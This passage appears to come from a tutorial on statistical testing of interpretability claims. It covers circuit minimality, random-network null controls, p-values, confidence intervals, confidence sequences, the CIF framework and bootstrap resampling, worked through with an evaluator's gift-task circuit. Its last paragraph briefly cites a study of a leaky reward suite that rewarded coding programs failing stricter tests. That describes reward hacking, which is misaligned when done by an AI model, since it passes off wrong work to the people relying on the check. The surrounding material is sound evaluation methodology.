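The main text lists the docstring circuit as minimal, but according to an appendix, only the induction and synthetic circuits passed the minimality test, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's connections could be distinguished from the useless ones. Among the circuits that failed, Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the later-year circuit and a fifth of the gift-task circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

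#### Comparisons with random circuits

Shi and colleagues also ran two less strict tests. The *sufficiency* test compares the circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits. Its null hypothesis is that the circuit would beat fewer than 90% of all such random circuits. To reject this at the 5% level, the circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100.

Of the four discovered circuits, the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the model's connections, and the gift-task and later-year circuits beat random circuits with 90%. The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit can fail by missing one important connection. If each connection had a 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all of a given set of 50 connections only about 0.5% of the time.

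The *partial necessity* test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit failed when the random circuits came from the whole model and so could overlap with the real one. Strangely, for the gift-task and later-year circuits, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This happened when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, but not when they set activations to zero. They concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit by.

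The gift-task circuit failed all three idealised tests but easily beat random circuits. It contains much of the mechanism, but it doesn't match the full model, includes some unnecessary connections, and leaves out other parts that carry information about the task.

#### Equivalence as the null hypothesis

The equivalence test of Shi and colleagues starts from the assumption that the circuit and model are equivalent, whereas a standard equivalence test, which a later section covers, assumes that the difference is larger than some margin and requires good data to show otherwise. A circuit can therefore pass Shi and colleagues' test because there are too few data to reject it. Suppose a circuit beats the model on 20% of inputs. It passes if tested on 10 inputs (p = 0.18) but clearly fails if tested on 100. The independence test has the same weakness, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they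 did not study how often either test misses a real difference.

The test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit whose logit difference was 0.001 below the model's on every prompt would fail despite being almost perfect, because it would never score higher than the model. A circuit that was 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the rest would pass. Setting a margin for the average difference would fix the first problem but not the second, because the second circuit's errors average to zero.

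### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found locations in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some reached significance by chance.

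*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Correcting for multiple tests would have solved the salmon problem, but it doesn't fix all of these cases, because some of the effects are far larger than chance would produce.

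The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to many copies of the network with random weights and count how often they score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value comes from the same formula as for the evaluator's random circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tried this with 100 random copies in three probing experiments.

In the first task, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer beat guessing with large effect sizes, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised networks. In the second task, probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised networks, and by much less than they beat the usual baseline of always guessing the most common answer.

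These probes work on random networks because much of the information is already in the input. Each word enters the network as its own list of numbers, called an embedding, and random layers scramble the embeddings without erasing them. A probe can therefore learn that "awful" goes with negative reviews even if the network has learned nothing about sentiment. The probe's improvement over guessing includes what it gets from the input, so measuring what training added requires a comparison with random networks.

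The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160M. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, whereas the trained layers preserved or slightly improved it. The final trained layers beat the randomised ones by about 25 standard deviations, so the model had learned something about geography beyond its embeddings.

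A layer that fails such a test may still contain the information. The sentiment result also doesn't prove that training added nothing, since the later layers showed a rising advantage over the random networks, though not a significant one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that beating a random network is a weak requirement. Several incompatible explanations might all meet it, and the test can't show which is right.

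### Repeating the search under the null

The best of many candidates can look good by chance, so a fair null for a discovered circuit has to include the search that found it. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), which concerns machine learning on repeated measurements of the same people, shows how much this matters. It simulated data with no real signal, picked the best of several models and calculated p-values in two ways, both with a target false positive rate of 5%. One method shuffled the labels only after choosing the model, and the other repeated the whole selection after each shuffle.

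| Candidate models | False positives, shuffling after selection | False positives, repeating the selection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 24% | 4% |

With one candidate there is nothing to select, and the two versions are identical.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, applied the stricter version to a search for attention heads. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, a mixture of Bs and Cs, and had it choose between two unrelated words. Neither word was correct, but raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 shifted the model's preference. To find the heads behind this shift, they ranked all 384 heads, tested the top 192 individually, kept 48 and then built a set of at most 12, adding one head at a time. They favoured sets whose removal eliminated the shift and whose patching reproduced it.

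For the null, the researchers paired each prompt that had many Bs with one that had few. In each of 99 trials, they swapped the "many" and "few" labels in about half the pairs, chosen at random, and reran the entire search. The real set of heads scored 2.69 (95% interval 2.55 to 2.80) on a measure in units of logit difference. None of the 99 trials reached that score, so the p-value was 0.01, the lowest possible with that many trials.

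The test worked for only one of the four ways Li, Khargonekar and Shen ordered the symbols. The other three always gave the same prompt for a given number of Bs, and copies of one prompt are not independent evidence. They also point out that rejecting this null does not show that the selected heads are the only mechanism.

The evaluator's new prompts remove selection bias from her estimate, but random circuits are still a weak comparison, because a search that optimises recovery should beat them almost by design. She would learn more by running the same search on a copy of GPT-2 Small with random weights.

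### Claims that beat the null

An explanation can beat a well-chosen null and still be wrong. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined sparse autoencoder features, which researchers often label by the text that activates them. It labelled each feature with the next word, or part of a word, that was most over-represented when the feature was active, and accepted the label if it was over-represented more than fourfold. All 16 null features, including random directions and scrambled versions of real features, failed this test.

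The study then took the 150 strongest features from each of four model layers and removed them one at a time. If a label is right, removing the feature should harm predictions of the labelled word more than other predictions. It did so for only 45% of the 405 features the study could evaluate (95% interval 29% to 58%), compared with 0.5% of matched controls. The labels were informative, but more than half of those that had passed the first test lacked causal support. Some of these may still be correct, because other components can compensate for a removed feature and hide its effect.

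Several circuits can also beat the same null, so a low p-value for one circuit does not show that it is the only circuit for the task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections but seemed to share a mechanism. Connections found only with one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance.

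### P-values and practical importance

In the 2025 LessWrong post *Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, Paul Bogdan, a psychology and neuroscience researcher who moved into interpretability, warns against settling for a p-value of 0.02. Bogdan reports that 74% of psychology studies with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. Since interpretability data are usually easy to get, Bogdan recommends collecting more until the p-value is below 0.001.

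This guards against false positives but not against effects that are certain but trivial. The test statistic for an average recovery $\hat{r}$ against a pass mark $c$ is

$$z = \frac{\hat{r} - c}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n} \times \frac{\hat{r} - c}{s}$$

so it grows with the square root of the number of prompts even if the effect stays the same. Suppose a circuit's average recovery is 0.855, just above the mark of 0.85, with the usual standard deviation of 0.25:

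| Prompts | z | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 0.00003 |

The last row easily meets Bogdan's standard, yet the circuit is only 0.005 above the mark. Bogdan similarly argues that large samples make it easy to find tiny associations between parts of a model, and that whether an effect size is impressive depends on the context. The evaluator should therefore report the size of the difference with its confidence interval, which the next section explains.

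One reader of the post asked about its claim that only about a quarter of significant p-values in a sound study should fall between 0.01 and 0.05. Bogdan replied that this figure came from simulations of studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Another reader objected to the advice that researchers can usually ignore the assumptions behind statistical tests. This reader argued that standard tests and intervals for correlations can be badly wrong when the data aren't normally distributed, and that resampling the data would be safer. Bogdan agreed that the data's distribution affects the p-value, but said the advice was mainly about comparing two groups, and suggested correlating ranks instead of raw values.

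The post makes exceptions for outliers, which can determine a result on their own, and for the assumption that observations are independent. To show why independence matters, Bogdan took activations from every token of a model's answers to 50 questions and trained a classifier to identify which answer each token came from. It was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing, because tokens from the same answer have similar activations. Treating thousands of such tokens as independent can make a p-value far too small. The evaluator could have the same problem if she generated 40,000 prompts from a handful of templates, because prompts from the same template may produce similar results.

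## Confidence intervals for a fixed explanation

The evaluator can combine her pass mark with a confidence interval in a rule that has three verdicts. If the interval for her circuit's average recovery runs from $L$ to $U$ and the mark is $c$, the rule is:

$$\text{pass if } L \ge c, \qquad \text{fail if } U < c, \qquad \text{otherwise undecided}$$

She chose the circuit before drawing the prompts, so the interval only has to cover the uncertainty in the circuit's average. With 100 independent prompts, the usual 95% interval is 0.87 ± 1.96 × 0.025, or 0.821 to 0.919. This contains the 0.85 threshold, so the result is inconclusive. If she drew 1,000 prompts and found the same average and standard deviation, the interval would shrink to between 0.855 and 0.885, and the circuit would pass.

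The table shows how often each verdict would occur for circuits with different true values, with the standard deviation still at 0.25.

| True recovery | Pass, 100 prompts | Undecided, 100 | Fail, 100 | Pass, 1,000 prompts | Undecided, 1,000 | Fail, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | under 0.01% | 48% | 52% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |
| 0.83 | 0.3% | 87% | 12% | under 0.01% | 28% | 72% |
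| 0.85 | 2.5% | 95% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 95% | 2.5% |
| 0.87 | 12% | 87% | 0.3% | 72% | 28% | under 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 52% | 48% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

With 100 prompts, a circuit with a true recovery of 0.83 passes 21% of the time if only its estimated recovery has to exceed 0.85. If the whole 95% confidence interval has to lie above 0.85, it passes 0.3% of the time. However, the stricter rule leaves most circuits near 0.85 undecided, even those whose true recovery is above it. A circuit with a true recovery of 0.87 needs about 1,230 prompts for an 80% chance of passing, and one at exactly 0.85 stays undecided 95% of the time regardless of the number of prompts.

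Industrial testing uses the same three verdicts. ISO's *Guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* (2022), an international standard for comparing uncertain measurements with a limit, applies them to properties such as the sulphur content of crude oil. It gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result. If a reviewer of a safety claim treats inconclusive results as passes, the developer gains by testing on few prompts, because a small sample rarely produces a clear fail. Treating them as fails gives the developer a reason to collect more data.

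### An undecided verdict on a clinical benchmark

A recent medical benchmark illustrates the rule, although it tests models' answers and not their internals. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) put 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises, to 28 models. Before running any of them, Epstein fixed a three-verdict rule for the highest-scoring model. That model was GPT-6 Astra Pro, which answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly (92.7%, 95% confidence interval 87.1% to 96.0%). The interval contained the pass mark of 95%, so the verdict was undecided. At the same accuracy with about 350 questions, the whole interval would fall below the pass mark.

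Epstein originally set the mark at 90% and raised it to 95% after seeing earlier results, but this did not affect the verdict because the interval contains both values. Errors in the answer key could change the verdict to a fail. If two of the leader's answers that were marked correct turned out to be wrong, the whole interval would fall below 95%. Epstein had already found one outdated answer in the key, on rheumatic fever, and correcting it raised the number of questions needed from about 205 to about 350.

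The interval also leaves out two sources of error that Epstein acknowledges, both of which also arise when evaluating circuits. First, the leader is the best of 28 models, so its score is more likely than the others' to be high by luck. Second, the rule calls for more questions after an undecided verdict but sets no maximum, so repeated checks would raise the chance of a wrong verdict.

### Hoeffding intervals

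The usual interval relies on the sample average being roughly normally distributed, which can fail in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 right-or-wrong questions and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When every answer is right, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the interval has no width. Bowyer et al. recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which Epstein used. Recovery scores clipped at 1 can cause the same problem. If the first ten prompts all score 1, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from 1 to 1.

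Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that is valid at any sample size. It assumes only that the scores lie between 0 and 1 and that the prompts are independent, which prompts from a shared template may not be. For a permitted error rate $\delta$, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval, it is

$$\hat{r} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The formula doesn't use the standard deviation, so the interval has to be wide enough for the most variable scores possible, half of them 0 and half of them 1. In the running example, the interval is 0.734 to 1 with 100 prompts and 0.827 to 0.913 with 1,000, so the verdict is still undecided. If the average stayed at 0.87, the evaluator would need about 4,600 prompts to pass the circuit, compared with about 600 using the usual interval.

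### The declared estimand

Asiaee developed Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF) to put valid intervals on experiments that intervene on a model's internals. A researcher who uses it must first declare three things: the population of inputs $\mathcal{D}$, the population of interventions $\Pi$, and a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. The estimand is the average score over both populations:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\, I \sim \Pi}\left[Y(X, I)\right]$$

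The evaluator's average recovery is a special case in which the intervention is always the same patch.

CIF also covers claims that a reduced model behaves like the original. To test such a claim, a researcher runs both models on one input, replaces some of their internal values with values from a second input, and records whether the two predictions differ. Fidelity is one minus the average disagreement. The interventions vary from run to run, and the claim depends on how many values the researcher swaps at a time, so $\Pi$ has to specify that number.

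### Repeated checks and confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% error rate only for a single check at a sample size fixed in advance, so adding prompts after an undecided verdict and checking again raises the chance of error. With unlimited checks, a standard test would eventually find an effect even where none exists. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) measured the problem in simulated surveys where the true effect was zero. A standard test run after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500, wrongly found an effect at some point in about 35% of the simulations. A method designed for repeated checks did so in under 5%.

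A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ that stays valid however often the researcher checks it:

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n \ge 1) \ge 1 - \delta$$

An ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage at each sample size separately, but not at all sample sizes simultaneously. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) show in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that simultaneous coverage is equivalent to validity under any stopping rule. An interval with simultaneous coverage therefore stays valid even if the evaluator stops sampling as soon as her circuit passes.

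The simplest version in CIF divides the permitted error among all the sample sizes. At sample size $n$, it uses a Hoeffding interval with error rate

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

Since the sum of $1/n^2$ over all $n$ is $\pi^2/6$, these rates add up to $\delta$, and the chance of even one miss is at most $\delta$. But the resulting interval is very wide. With 1,000 prompts it extends 0.095 to either side of the estimate, and the evaluator would need about 31,000 prompts to pass a circuit that averaged 0.87.

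Better constructions give much narrower intervals. One by Howard and colleagues stays at most twice as wide as the usual fixed-sample interval as the sample grows by five orders of magnitude. Offsetting a doubled width takes about four times as many prompts, or roughly 2,400 in the running example.

### The betting construction

Asiaee gets the best results with a method from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. Imagine a gambler who thinks that the true average is not $m$. She starts with one unit of money and, before each prompt, bets on whether the score will be above or below $m$. After $n$ prompts she has

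$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \bigl(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\bigr)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size of her bet, positive if she expects scores above $m$ and negative if she expects them below. If $m$ really is the true average, the game is fair and no strategy makes money on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that she ever reaches $1/\delta$ units to at most $\delta$. For 95% confidence, this means that a gambler who turns one unit into 20 has good evidence that $m$ is wrong. The researcher runs this game for every candidate $m$, and the values that no gambler has yet ruled out form the confidence sequence.

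In the earlier case from the running example, 80% of prompts have a recovery of 0.995 and the rest have 0.37. Suppose a gambler bets against 0.85 with a constant $\lambda$ of 0.29. Each good prompt multiplies her money by 1.042, and each bad one multiplies it by 0.861. Over 100 prompts with 80 gains and 20 losses, her money grows by about 35%, so it reaches 20 times its starting value after about 1,000 prompts, compared with 31,000 for the Hoeffding sequence.

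A constant bet of 0.29 is close to ideal for this population, but the evaluator wouldn't know that in advance. Asiaee's algorithm starts with no bet and adjusts it after each score, so it would probably need more prompts. If the scores varied less, the test would need far fewer. If every prompt recovered exactly 0.87, the gambler would never lose, and even with Asiaee's cap of 0.5 on bets, she would reach 20 after about 300 prompts.

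### Results on MNIST

Asiaee first applied CIF to a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with over 98% accuracy. He reduced its second hidden layer from 512 units to 256, 128 or 64 in four ways. Hard pruning set units to zero, soft replacement merged units using learned linear formulas, variance-based pruning removed the units whose activations varied least, and random pruning was the baseline. In each run, he took two images, swapped each retained unit's value with a fixed probability, and compared the predictions of the original and reduced networks.

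At a swap probability of 0.5, none of the 12 reduced models could be certified at a fidelity of 0.90. The best, variance-based pruning with 256 units, agreed with the original on 69% of runs. After 5,000 runs, its interval extended less than 0.05 to either side, so it clearly fails under the three-verdict rule. Hard pruning agreed on about 10% of runs, roughly the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

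Several models passed with a swap probability of 0.1. The table gives the number of runs that each type of confidence sequence needed to certify a fidelity of 0.90.

| Reduction | Units kept | Estimated fidelity | Runs, Hoeffding | Runs, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-based pruning | 256 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Soft replacement | 256 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Soft replacement | 128 | 0.956 | 3,393 | 131 |
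| Random pruning | 256 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |
| Soft replacement | 64 | 0.929 | over 10,000 | 1,813 |
| Variance-based pruning | 128 | 0.917 | over 10,000 | 4,725 |

The 64 runs in the first row are the minimum for this method. Even an unreduced copy of the network, which never disagreed with the original, needed 64. Bets are capped at 0.5, so when the gambler bets against a disagreement rate of 0.10, each run without disagreement multiplies her money by at most 1.05. Growing one unit to 20 therefore takes at least 62 runs, and the algorithm's small opening bets add two more.

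The number of runs needed close to the threshold depends heavily on luck. The test of the model in the last row took 4,725 runs in the main experiment, but a median of 1,217 when Asiaee repeated it with five random seeds. A researcher planning an evaluation should not treat figures like these as fixed.

### Results on GPT-2 Small

For the gift task, Asiaee restored circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads from the clean run and measured recovery. Each circuit had a budget of 2,000 runs.

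| Heads in circuit | Average recovery | Runs to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Runs to certify 0.90, betting | Runs to certify 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

The largest circuit needed 102 runs with betting and 1,875 with Hoeffding, about 18 times as many. After 2,000 runs, the betting intervals extended about 0.005 to either side of the estimate, compared with 0.070 for Hoeffding. The evaluator's circuit would take much longer to certify than any of these, because its scores vary more and its average is only 0.02 above the threshold. By comparison, the 13-head circuit was 0.072 above 0.90.

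Asiaee also checked that the intervals are as reliable as the theory guarantees, by evaluating one of the reduced MNIST models 500 times in each of several settings. In the harshest setting, Asiaee checked the interval after every 10 runs and stopped the evaluation as soon as the interval excluded a value chosen in advance. The 95% betting intervals still contained the true fidelity 96.6% of the time, and the 90% intervals 93.0%. The Hoeffding intervals always contained it in every setting, which confirms that they are wider than necessary. Asiaee did not run these checks on GPT-2.

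### Sensitivity to the interventions

A fidelity score can depend strongly on the declared interventions. On MNIST, variance-based pruning with 256 units had a fidelity of 0.990 at a swap probability of 0.1 and 0.689 at 0.5. Both figures are correct, but a paper that reported only one would mislead readers about the reduced model.

How disagreement is measured can also matter. Asiaee compared three measures on one reduced model. At swap probabilities up to 0.2, all three gave a fidelity between 0.94 and 0.99, with overlapping intervals. At 0.5, counting differing predictions gave 0.674, while a capped distance between the two output distributions gave 0.578. These intervals did not overlap. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, from weak to strong. For circuits, changing the ablation method can have a similar effect.

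### Sampling directed at failures

Once some interventions have exposed failures, a researcher will want to try more like them. A plain average would then underestimate fidelity, because the sample contains too many hard cases. CIF corrects for this with weights. It draws most interventions from the declared distribution $\Pi$ and a share $\alpha$ from another distribution $\tilde{q}$, which concentrates on likely failures. The weight of each score is

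$$w = \frac{\Pi(I)}{q(I)}, \qquad q = (1-\alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde{q}$$

For example, suppose one kind of intervention makes up 10% of $\Pi$ and fails half the time, while the other kinds never fail. The true failure rate is 5%. If $\alpha$ is 0.3 and all the extra draws go to the kind that fails, it makes up 37% of the runs, and the raw failure rate is 18.5%. Weighting each of those runs by 0.10/0.37, or 0.27, brings the estimate back to 5%. No weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, here 1.43, which stops a few runs from dominating the estimate. The researcher can choose $\tilde{q}$ using all the results so far, but has to fix it before seeing the next score.

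In practice, directed sampling did not reduce the number of runs needed. Asiaee compared plain sampling with two directed versions, one that favoured units with large weights in the next layer and one that learned from past failures. The first task was to show that a poor reduced model had a fidelity below 0.70, and the second was to certify a borderline one at 0.90. The figures are medians over five seeds.

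| Sampling | Runs to show fidelity below 0.70 | Runs to certify 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 88 | 1,217 |
| Favouring large weights | 201 | 1,708 |
| Learning from failures | 118 | 3,800 |

Asiaee concludes that directed sampling is better suited to finding failures than to certifying high fidelity. The version that learned from failures beat plain sampling on three of the five seeds in the first task, but plain sampling had the lowest median in both tasks. The best reason to direct sampling at failures is to collect examples of them, and the weights let a researcher do that without biasing the main estimate.

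### Comparing two circuits or searching many

To compare two circuits, the evaluator should test both on the same prompts and calculate an interval for the difference. Prompts that are hard for one circuit are often hard for the other, and subtracting the scores removes this shared variation. If both circuits have a standard deviation of 0.25 and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference is

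$$\sqrt{0.25^2 + 0.25^2 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.25^2} \approx 0.16$$

With separate sets of prompts, the corresponding figure is 0.35, so she would need about five times as many prompts for each circuit to get the same precision.

The type of interval can still determine whether a difference is distinguishable from zero. When Asiaee compared soft replacement with random pruning in this way, at 256 units and a swap probability of 0.5, the estimated difference had a magnitude of 0.033. The Hoeffding interval extended 0.067 to either side and contained zero, while the betting interval extended 0.016 and excluded it.

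All of these guarantees apply to a circuit or comparison chosen in advance. Suppose the evaluator instead tried 20 circuits on the same 1,000 prompts and kept the best, which averaged 0.87. The Bonferroni correction lowers each interval's error rate from 5% to 0.25%. The multiplier in the usual interval rises from 1.96 to 3.02, and the interval widens to run from 0.846 to 0.894, so the verdict is undecided again. In the betting version, the gambler must reach 400 units instead of 20, which takes about twice as long because her money grows at a roughly constant percentage rate.

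The Bonferroni correction becomes very strict when a search covers hundreds of components. A researcher can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among those accepted. Circuits tested on the same prompts have related scores, which can be a problem for the standard method. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* points to a version that uses evidence such as the gambler's winnings and remains valid under any dependence between the tests. Asiaee names this version as the next step for CIF.

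### What a certificate leaves open

A CIF certificate covers one score, averaged over one declared population. Asiaee states that it doesn't show whether the score captures the mechanism of interest. In his GPT-2 results, for example, the three-head circuit passes at 0.90 almost as quickly as the 13-head circuit, even though it contains only name movers and omits the heads that work out which name to copy. Restoring the clean values of the final copying step is enough to recover the answer, so high recovery is poor evidence that a circuit explains the whole computation.

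Faithfulness scores can also rank the worse circuit higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four discovery methods on four tasks, including the gift task. They scored faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's, then measured how often the circuit gave the model's answer on new prompts. Depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score gave the model's answer less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

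They traced part of the problem to ablation, which changes the inputs to the circuit's own components. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong preference in 96 of 100 selected cases. Agreement on answers is only another metric. Each score also came from 100 prompts, so some of the reversals may be noise.

The certificate also doesn't cover prompts outside the declared population. The evaluator's templates generate one kind of sentence, while people who use a deployed model write whatever they like. She can test how far her result extends by trying the circuit on other kinds of prompt, though this only covers the kinds she thinks to try. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), for example, takes a circuit found on one variant of a task and compares its faithfulness on a second variant with that of a circuit found directly on the second.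 To judge whether a shortfall is real, it estimates a noise floor, which is the difference that resampling alone could produce between two scores for the same circuit on 200 prompts.

A high average can hide rare failures. A problem that affects 1% of prompts can lower average recovery by at most 0.01, and a sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of missing it. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared the outputs of the gift-task circuit and the full model on a million pairs of original and corrupted prompts. The divergence averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit respond to romantic contexts. The dataset contained only eight objects, so others might cause unseen failures.

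The same paper shows how to put a limit on the worst cases. If the evaluator draws $n$ independent prompts, the chance that at least one of them is among the worst 5% of the population is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

This reaches 95% at 59 prompts, so after testing that many she can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of all prompts have a recovery below the lowest she observed. To lower that 5% to 1%, she needs 299 prompts. She could also declare a different estimand in CIF, such as the share of prompts with a recovery below 0.5, and try to certify that it is under 1%. With Asiaee's cap on bets, that would take at least 600 runs, even if none had a recovery below 0.5.

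## Resampling prompts and seeds

Formula-based intervals suit averages of independent scores. But prompts are often not independent, and some quantities, such as a median recovery or the overlap between two circuits, have no simple formula for an interval. The *bootstrap* can estimate uncertainty in both cases by redrawing the data with replacement and repeating the analysis on each new set.

### The bootstrap step by step

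With her original 100 recovery scores, the evaluator would:

1. Draw 100 scores at random from the 100, returning each one before the next draw. Some prompts will appear two or three times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the average of the new set.
3. Repeat the first two steps 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 averages and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is a 95% interval.

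If 80 prompts have a recovery of 0.995 and 20 have 0.37, about 95% of resamples contain between 12 and 28 low-recovery prompts, so their average recovery lies between 0.82 and 0.92. This matches the interval from the formula. Computing the median of each resample instead of the average would give an interval for the median.

The bootstrap can't reveal failures that the sample missed. If every prompt scored 1, the bootstrap interval has zero width, as does the usual interval. More resamples don't help, because they only make the calculation more precise.

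An error in the use of the bootstrap can hide this limit. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that 9.1% of the connections they examined in GPT-2 Small had a positive score on the gift task in some of ten samples and a negative score in others. To filter out such connections, they calculated an interval for each score from $\tau$ = 10 bootstrap resamples:

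$$\mu \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the score across resamples. But $\sigma$ already estimates the standard error, so dividing it by $\sqrt{\tau}$ makes the interval too narrow. With this formula, the evaluator's 100 prompts would give an interval of 0.855 to 0.885 from 10 resamples, and her circuit would pass. With 1,000 resamples, the interval would shrink to between 0.868 and 0.872 without any new data. The filter's "95%" is therefore not a confidence level, although the filter did improve CPR on all six validation tests.

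### A fixed circuit or a repeated search

If an evaluator keeps the circuit fixed and resamples only the test prompts, the resulting interval describes how much that circuit's score might change with new prompts. It doesn't show whether the search would find the same circuit again. To test that, a researcher has to resample the prompts used for discovery and rerun the whole search on each resample, including scoring the connections and applying the cut-off.

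If $D^*$ is a resampled dataset, $C$ the original circuit and $\mathcal{A}$ the search procedure, the two calculations are:

$$\text{fixed circuit: } \hat{r}(C, D^*) \qquad\qquad \text{repeated search: } C^* = \mathcal{A}(D^*)$$

A circuit's recovery may be known to within 0.01 even when repeating the search would return quite different connections. A researcher who wants to monitor a particular set of heads mainly needs the interval for the fixed circuit, but claiming that the circuit's connections are *the* mechanism for the gift task also requires repeating the search.

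### Which unit to resample

The right unit depends on what the claim is supposed to generalise to.

| Claim | What to redraw |
|---|---|
| The circuit works on more prompts from the same templates | Prompts within each template |
| The circuit works on new wordings of the task | Whole templates |
| The search would find this circuit again | Discovery prompts, with a new search each time |
| A probe or autoencoder feature doesn't depend on one training run | The seed of the probe or autoencoder |
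| Models trained in this way develop the mechanism | The training seed of the model |

Suppose the evaluator's 1,000 prompts come from 20 templates with 50 prompts each, and the recoveries of prompts from the same template have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.1. With $m$ prompts per template, the standard error becomes

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{0.25}{\sqrt{1000}}\sqrt{1 + 49 \times 0.1} \approx 0.019$$

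This standard error is 2.4 times the value for independent prompts, so the 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 169 independent ones. The interval widens from [0.855, 0.885] to [0.832, 0.908], which changes the verdict from pass to undecided. A clustered bootstrap, which draws 20 templates with replacement and keeps all 50 prompts for each draw, gives a similar result.

More prompts from the same templates would barely narrow the interval, which would still run from about 0.835 to 0.905 even with unlimited prompts from each. She needs more templates. If the average stayed at 0.87, about 71 templates with 50 prompts each would be enough to pass.

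She needs the wider interval only if she wants to generalise beyond her templates to the gift task as a whole, because she must then treat the 20 templates as a sample. Her original estimand was the average over all the prompts that those templates could generate. For that narrower claim the templates are fixed, so she can resample prompts within each one, and the circuit still passes.

Ignoring clusters can make an uncertainty interval much too narrow. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined 2,821 cases in which a faulty check had rewarded a program that failed stricter tests, and judged that 47.6% of these programs were really wrong. If the cases were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 45.7% to 49.4%. But many cases came from the same coding tasks, and resampling whole tasks gave an interval of 36.4% to 60.5%.

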